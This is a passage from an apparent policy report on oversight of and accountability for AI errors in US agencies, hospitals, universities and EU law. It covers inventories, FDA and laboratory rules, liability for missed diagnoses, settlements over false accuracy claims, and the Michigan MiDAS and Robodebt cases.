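| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
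| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no update |

The deadline led agencies to withdraw several tools and publish more about others. The Energy Department's decision may also have been correct, because agencies don't normally base decisions about anyone's rights on an office assistant that drafts emails. But a complete inventory entry shows only that an agency says it followed the practices. A veteran can't learn from the nine fields how often the software that helps review colonoscopy results is wrong.

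The most serious gap was at the Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their faces against a database. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that officers were using the app before ICE had finished the impact assessment or the procedures for monitoring it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told FedScoop that government shutdowns did not excuse the department's silence in April, because everyone had known the deadline was coming.

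### Changes since April

DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had filled in most of the missing information for its high-impact uses. The department also removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safety information it had published. ICE changed a license plate reader's status back to "pilot", which exempts it from the seven practices, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

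Other changes were improvements. The department reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond since 2019. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year, and identified the tool's vendor and risks.

In September the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including outright bans. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's rules on written reasons, yearly renewal and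 publication should still apply when DHS waives one of the seven practices. Those rules may not apply when DHS waives its own additional requirements. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards the administration set.

Smaller agencies have more basic problems. In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Managers said that a pilot to flag possible fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed and has the better case, because fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI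 game* (2026). FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that another watchdog found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the IRS's high-impact models.

Staff cuts may make the oversight requirement harder to meet. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to an IT official at the Agriculture Department. Under M-25-21, an agency without enough people to oversee a high-impact tool has to find them, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool.

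OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a separate memo on buying language models, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require contract terms on political neutrality and truthfulness, and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that break those terms. Agencies must also ask vendors for benchmark scores on accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The OMB memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Neither it nor M-25-22, the earlier purchasing memo, sets a maximum error rate.

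### US hospitals and medical devices

The FDA's testing rules mostly apply to medical device vendors. The agency does not require hospitals to test cleared AI tools on their own patients. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If a device may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer within the same period. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counts the cases in which the tool worked. These rules usually don't cover AI scribes, because the FDA does not generally treat software that only drafts notes as a medical device.

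Vendors normally need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, however, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the vendor describes its planned changes, how it will test each one, the results the new version must achieve and how the changes would affect risks to patients. If the new version passes, the vendor can release it without another application.

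These plans are the closest the FDA comes to setting an error limit for updates. A vendor might commit, for example, to release a retrained lung-clot detector only if its sensitivity and specificity both stay above 90%. The limit would apply to the vendor's test cases, so the hospital's results could differ. The hospital would not see a new clearance when the software changed, so it has more reason to ask for notice of updates in its contract.

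The FDA is now trying to measure how devices perform after sale. It has contracted ECRI, a patient safety organization, to develop a method, and ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build a framework for tracking devices over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, disclosed the contract on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. The contract could eventually give hospitals comparable figures, but it does not require them to monitor anything.

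ECRI now also accepts reports of AI errors through its network for reporting device problems (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). At the November event, Schabacker said reports had begun to arrive. He also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to take a tool offline before they introduce it. The FDA's rules leave that decision to hospitals.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI. It recommends that hospitals test tools locally, monitor them according to risk and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and sets no error limits. Hospitals may adopt it anyway, because they are used to preparing for the Joint Commission's inspections.

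Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested the tools, how well the tools performed and how they maintain them. The requirement helps a hospital that buys a tool like the Epic Sepsis Model from its records vendor, but not one that buys a separate AI scribe from a company outside the certification program. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping these disclosure requirements, so a hospital that depends on the information should require it in the contract.

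Hospitals that receive federal money also have a binding duty to avoid discrimination. Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The rule does not require hospitals to measure error rates for each group. A tool can be less accurate for one group without using any of these characteristics as an input, so a hospital could comply with the rule and still not detect the difference in accuracy.

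Models that hospitals build for themselves fit poorly into a regulatory system designed for commercial products. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the idea.

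### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes vendors responsible for most of the testing. Vendors of high-risk AI must test it against metrics and limits they set beforehand, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level in the instructions. The act does not define an appropriate level, although it calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

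Deployers must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the tool as instructed could pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the vendor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use many high-risk tools. However, the act does not require deployers to measure accuracy on their own cases.

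This is a weakness because a deployer may have no reason to suspect a risk until it measures one. If a vendor declares a sensitivity of 95% but the tool finds only 87% of cases at a particular hospital, staff could not tell from the instructions. The duty to monitor could lead a careful hospital to check, but the act does not require it to test a particular number of cases or compare the result with the declared figure.

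These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Hospitals can use the act's list of duties now, for example by asking for the accuracy figures that vendors must later declare.

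The EU's AI Act leaves room for a dispute like the American one over "principal basis". A tool on the act's high-risk list can escape that category if it does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, so it is harder to exploit than the American one.

### Universities

No US federal law specifically requires a university to test an AI writing detector, monitor it or keep its false positive rate below a limit. M-25-21 covers federal agencies, and the FDA's rules cover medical devices. Under general laws, however, universities that take federal money must not discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability, and public universities must give students due process before serious discipline. These duties give a university a strong reason to know how its detector performs on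 second-language writers' work, but they don't specify how to measure this.

The EU's AI Act will set stricter requirements for high-risk uses, which include AI that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned or detects prohibited behavior during tests. This clearly covers automated grading. Coverage is less clear for a detector used on take-home essays, because an essay may not count as a test. But a university that also uses the detector's score to decide a grade would have trouble arguing that the act does not apply.

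### Laboratory tests and bank models

A US regulation, 42 CFR 493.1253, already requires a medical laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared test of more than minimal complexity to check the manufacturer's performance figures before reporting any patient's result. The laboratory must show that it can achieve comparable accuracy, consistency between repeated measurements and range of measurable values, and confirm that the manufacturer's normal range suits its own patients. A laboratory that modifies a test or develops its own must also determine, among other things, the smallest amount the test can detect and which other substances interfere with it.

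The checks continue once the test is in use. Staff regularly run control samples with known values, and they can't release patients' results until the controls pass. For many tests, an outside organization also sends five samples three times a year without revealing their values. Regulators set the permitted error. A glucose result, for example, must be within 8% or 6 milligrams per deciliter of the target, whichever is greater. The laboratory usually needs at least four acceptable results out of five. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it can face sanctions, including having to stop offering the test.

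A small sample works well here for telling reliable laboratories from unreliable ones. A laboratory whose results are acceptable 95% of the time would fail about 2% of testing rounds, while one whose results are acceptable 60% of the time would fail about two-thirds.

Bank regulators take a looser approach. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator told banks to validate the models they use, including models they buy from vendors. A bank had to understand a vendor's evidence, test the model on its own business, compare predictions with outcomes and plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. People independent of the model's developers had to be able to challenge it. In April 2026 regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter, more flexible version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version keeps the general approach but excludes generative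 AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Neither version sets a maximum error rate.

### What would carry over to AI?

The laboratory rule's basic idea, that the buyer should reproduce the vendor's result before relying on it, would transfer well to AI. Under such a rule, Emory would have compared its lung-clot software's sensitivity at Emory with Aidoc's 94.86% before launch, and would probably have had to record the version and threshold. A stricter standard for modified tests would suit models that hospitals retrain on their own patients, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis alert, and could also fill part of the gap that Gottlieb describes.

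Laboratories often check accuracy with about 20 samples, but that would be too few for an AI tool that gives yes-or-no answers. Each laboratory sample shows how far the result is from the true value. If these differences have a standard deviation of 3%, the average of 20 has a standard error of only about 0.7%. A yes-or-no answer provides much less information, so 20 correct answers in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

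Control samples would partly work for AI, because a hospital can rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update. But notes and summaries often have no single right answer to compare the output with.

The most useful principle from banking is that an institution that buys a model is still responsible for checking it. Having independent reviewers challenge the model would also help. But voluntary guidance is likely to work less well in a small clinic than in a large bank. Large banks employ teams of specialists for this work, and they lose their own money when a lending model is bad. A small clinic has no such team, and most of the harm from its errors falls on patients.

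### Should the law set a number?

The main argument against fixed limits is that a tool's error rate can vary from place to place. If a regulator required lung-clot software to find 85% of clots, BriefCase would pass at Emory but could fail at a hospital with a larger share of older clots. That hospital might then have to switch off a useful tool because of the patients it treats.

A limit on error rates can also become outdated. One based on the AI-writing detectors of 2023 would be far too lenient for the best detectors now. Vendors could also meet a limit by counting errors in whatever way favors them, and a single number can't reflect how much harm an error does.

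The argument for requiring a numerical limit is that institutions left to choose their own limits may choose none, or change them when they become inconvenient. UK police chiefs soon abandoned their stricter face-matching threshold, and the Home Office tested its asylum summaries without having published a limit. Inspectors also need a requirement they can enforce. They criticized the Small Business Administration and the US tax agency for missing procedures and records, which are much easier to check than whether performance is "appropriate" when no one has defined the term. Experts at the US standards institute's workshops on monitoring also complained that they had no agreed thresholds for action.

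Regulators could meet the strongest objection by borrowing from the laboratory rules. They apply those rules' limits to standard samples that every laboratory receives, so a laboratory doesn't fail because its patients are sicker. For AI tasks with clear right answers, such as matching faces or recording the name of a drug, regulators could likewise apply limits to a standard set of test cases. For other tasks, the law could require each institution to publish its own limit before testing, report how its results compare and stop using a tool that exceeds the limit. An institution could still choose a lenient limit, but it would have to defend that choice in public.

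The law could already set a fixed limit on false positives in face matching, because the UK's National Physical Laboratory has built a suitable test. If the limit had been 1% for every group in that test, the software police were using would have failed at a threshold of 0.85, where the rate for Black women was 1.2%, and passed at 0.90. Meeting the limit on a test database would not guarantee the same rate on the far larger police database. But under such a law, police chiefs could not have lowered the threshold to 0.80 after complaints about lost leads. They would have had to keep the stricter setting, buy better software or ask Parliament to change the limit.

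## Who answers for an error, and what can the affected person do?

A patient harmed by an AI error can sue the doctor, the hospital or the vendor, but must prove that someone was careless or the product was defective, and that this caused the harm. A person whose benefit an agency wrongly stopped usually has an easier case, because they can challenge the decision without showing whose mistake it was. Both first have to find out that there was an error.

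### A missed lung clot

Suppose a hospital uses AI to find urgent scans. The tool fails to flag a lung clot, so the scan waits in the queue. A radiologist then overlooks the clot too, and the patient dies. The table gives the family's options under the law of a typical US state.

| Who | Claim | What the family must prove | What is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Negligence | A careful radiologist would have seen the clot in time to save the patient | How much a careful radiologist may rely on the tool |
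| Hospital | Its employee's negligence, or its own in choosing, setting up or monitoring the tool | The radiologist was an employee, or a careful hospital would have prevented the error | Which checks a careful hospital carries out |
| Vendor | Product liability | A defective design or inadequate warning caused the death | That a safer design was possible |

One missed clot does not prove that the tool was defective. If a vendor truthfully says its software misses 5% of clots, it will miss some patients' clots even when it works as designed. The family would need more evidence, such as proof that the vendor knew the tool often missed older clots and did not warn the hospital. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says patients may struggle to get information about how a product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design and to show that the AI caused the harm.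 The defendants may also blame one another, and their contracts may change who pays.

In the US, regulatory clearance doesn't usually protect the vendor of an AI medical device from state-law claims over its safety. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks most such claims but that 510(k) clearance generally does not, and nearly all AI devices were cleared through 510(k).

A new EU directive will help patients with some of these problems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Courts can order a vendor to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the vendor doesn't comply. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a patient may only need to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

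Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable doctor would do, may come to include using AI. A radiologist could then face a claim for ignoring a correct AI warning as well as for trusting a wrong one.

### Proving that the error caused the harm

Even with clear proof of carelessness, the family must usually show that the patient would more likely than not have survived with proper care. Suppose 10% of similar patients die when doctors treat the clot promptly and 15% die when treatment is late. Of every 15 patients who die after a delay, 10 would have died anyway. The chance that the delay caused a particular death is therefore:

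(15% − 10%) / 15% ≈ 33%

The family would lose on these figures alone, although the delay caused a third of such deaths. The chance that the delay caused this death is above 50% only if the delay more than doubles the risk of dying. Evidence about this patient, such as the size of the clot, could raise or lower that chance. Some US states also let families claim for the lost chance of survival itself.

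The family also needs records of what the tool did. The hospital's logs could show whether the tool flagged the scan and which version and threshold it used. Local test results could show that the hospital knew about a weakness. A hospital that never tested the tool would have to explain why, even if it worried that the results could be used as evidence against it.

### Who should pay, according to the AMA

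The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants doctors to bear less of the liability when AI harms patients. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

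In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes what it wants:

| Party | The AMA's position |
|---|---|
| Physicians | No liability if an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended |
| AI companies | Must carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance |
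| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and health technology vendors | Responsible for harmful errors if they require the use of a particular AI product |

The case for a shield is strongest when a doctor has no way to check the AI. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may be unable to verify the inputs. The case is weaker for an AI scribe, because the doctor was at the appointment and can correct the note. The phrase "as intended" is also vague. If a vendor instructs doctors to check every output, a doctor who only skims one may not qualify for the shield.

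Protecting doctors from liability could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case over a death after heart screening, the software developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law had also protected the doctors, the family could have lost both claims. Lawmakers who want to protect doctors should also make vendors or hospitals liable and require them to carry enough insurance to pay claims.

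The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit from the liability shield, but it also argues that worries about liability make them hesitant to adopt AI. According to the AMA, the federal rule against discriminatory algorithms already applies to physicians as well as hospitals.

Hospitals and device makers have different priorities. The views Bettelheim reports are about monitoring and FDA rules and do not respond directly to the AMA. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because many AI systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. That is a good reason to make vendors share information, but a hospital can still compare a tool's outputs with the right answers, and often only the hospital has the patients' records. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and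 to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the US are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He said responsibility varies by case and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". But the Alabama ruling shows that a developer can still win.

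### A wrongly stopped benefit

Suppose a benefits agency's software attributes another person's wages to a woman with a similar name, and the agency stops her payments. She can appeal on the ground that she didn't earn the money, without having to prove that the vendor wrote bad software or that a caseworker was careless.

She may also have a claim about the procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stops their payments. For other benefits, courts apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs:

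- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The second factor makes an agency's error rate legally relevant. If one in five of the software's recommendations to stop a payment is wrong, the agency will have trouble defending a procedure that cuts people off before anyone checks. Courts consider the risk of error across cases in general, so the woman would need the agency's figures as well as her own payslips. But the agency may never have measured its error rate, or may refuse to disclose it.

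The usual remedy is to restore the payments. Compensation for an eviction or a ruined credit record is much harder to get. US governments are immune from many damages claims, and English courts can cancel an unlawful decision but rarely award damages for unlawfulness alone. The new EU directive would not help either, because it covers injury and damage to property or data, but not lost benefits.

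### Have institutions been held to account?

The clearest rulings against institutions in 2025 and 2026 concern universities. A New York court cleared Orion Newby's record in 2026, and the ombudsman for England and Wales upheld complaints from students after AI detectors flagged their work. The universities lost because of how they had handled the evidence, not because of the detectors' error rates. Alvi Choudhury is still seeking damages from the police over his arrest.

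None of these few rulings awarded damages for a missed diagnosis. But public rulings can't show how often institutions pay for AI errors, because many injury claims settle privately and some people never learn that AI was involved.

A slightly earlier settlement did more for people beyond the claimant. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. The police also agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, and to audit cases since 2017 in which they had used face matching to get an arrest warrant. The audit could help people who did not know they had a claim.

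### Pieces Technologies and the 1 in 100,000 claim

Regulators can act against a false accuracy claim before anyone proves an injury. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patients' data in real time. The Texas Attorney General reached a settlement with the company and, in a September 2024 press release, called its accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals.

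WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) lists what Pieces agreed to do. For five years, if it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used for training, and disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients.

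Pieces paid no penalty and denies wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement did not mention safety, and that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations by severity. The settlement does not establish the true rate, and the state's announcement does not give one.

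Buyers had good reason to doubt the figure anyway. Supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The figure would also mean little unless buyers knew whether it was a rate per sentence or per summary. The duty to explain how the figure was calculated addresses this problem, and would be useful if applied to any vendor's advertising.

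### Workado and the 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, claimed that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The agency alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model only for academic text, while telling customers it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

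The FTC proposed an order in April 2025 and approved it on 28 August (Frankfurt Kurnit). The order bars Workado from advertising its detector's accuracy without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must keep that evidence (State AG Report, *FTC Calls Out Workado’s Misleading AI Detection Claims*). It also had to retract its claims and notify its customers (CyberScoop).

The detector was built for academic writing but tested on general content, so a university should not treat 53% as its accuracy on student essays, which might be much higher. The case still shows universities that a vendor's accuracy figure can be wrong for text unlike the detector's training data.

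Neither settlement compensated patients or students, and neither required the institutions that had used the tools to recheck their past decisions. Workado's notice went to its customers, so a student accused by a customer might not have known about it.

### What redress needs in order to work

An affected person needs to know that software was involved and why the institution reached its decision. They also need the record behind the decision and access to someone with the power to reverse it. The institution also has to look for other people affected by the same fault, because most of them won't appeal.

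Suppose an agency wrongly stops 1,000 people's benefits, 10% of them appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed. That would leave 910 people without their money, even though the appeals process would seem to work well. The agency would be seriously mistaken to treat the low number of appeals as a sign of accuracy.

European courts have strengthened people's rights to be given reasons and to have a human review decisions. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated systems, and people can contest many of those it permits. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An institution therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve the result. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data,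 and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

### Michigan and Robodebt

Two government systems failed on nearly all of these points. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts. Both applied fixed rules written by people, whereas most current AI learns from data.

| What redress needs | Michigan, 2013–2015 | Australia, 2015–2019 |
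|---|---|---|
| Notice | Questions went to online accounts that many people no longer checked | Some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector |
| Reasons | Notices did not properly explain why the agency suspected fraud | Letters did not properly explain how the agency had calculated the debt |
| Access to the record | People had ten days to answer questions about claims that were sometimes years old | People had to find old payslips, which officials had previously requested from employers |
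| A human who can reverse the result | Judges could, but many people missed the deadline to appeal | Tribunal members could, for the people who appealed |
| A search for others | Followed lawsuits | Followed a court case in 2019 |

Michigan's later review found that about 85% of 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong too. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure how much the staff helped, but their involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable. The state had demanded penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits and seized wages and tax refunds. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that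 year.

Robodebt's main fault was averaging annual income evenly across fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The system could divide the year's A$26,000 from tax records by 26 and conclude that the person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand money back.

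Individual appeals exposed this fault early but did not stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. His rulings were not public, and the government did not appeal against them but went on using the method for other people. Only in November 2019 did it concede in the Federal Court that the method could not prove a debt. By then it had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. It agreed to refund the money and later settled a class action for A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

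Because both systems followed fixed rules, officials could find other victims by listing everyone to whom the software had applied the faulty rule. AI makes this harder because a scribe may invent an allergy in one patient's note and write the next note correctly, so the hospital has no faulty rule to search by. It could list every note written by the same version of the software and check a random sample to decide whether to review them all, but only if it had kept the version number, input and output for each case. An agency should also stop collecting disputed debts during the search, so people don't lose money while they wait.

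### What incident reports can and cannot show

Reports from many institutions can reveal a fault that each would take for an isolated mistake. ECRI, the patient safety organization, opened its confidential reporting network to AI errors, malfunctions and near misses in August 2026. If five hospitals reported allergies missing from notes after the same update to an AI scribe, ECRI could warn the others. The reports would need to include the software version and settings.

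*ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a care decision. These are percentages of leaders, so they don't measure how often AI outputs are wrong. A leader who saw one bad note among 100,000 would count the same as one who saw hundreds.

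Counts of incident reports can't give an error rate either, because they also depend on how often people use a tool, notice its errors and report them:

Reports = uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes written | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Notes with an error | 2% | 1% |
| Errors noticed | 10% | 50% |
| Noticed errors reported | 5% | 20% |
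| Reports | 10 | 100 |

Hospital B's AI scribe makes half as many errors as Hospital A's, but Hospital B files ten times as many error reports because its staff check more carefully and report more of what they find. A regulator that ranked hospitals by number of reports would penalize the better hospital and discourage reporting.

Confidentiality also encourages staff to report errors, but patients learn nothing from a confidential report. Hospitals in England have a separate legal duty to tell patients about safety incidents that cause at least moderate harm, which would include a serious injury from an AI error. Hospitals elsewhere could do the same voluntarily, and tell patients when AI contributed to the error so that they know which records to ask for.
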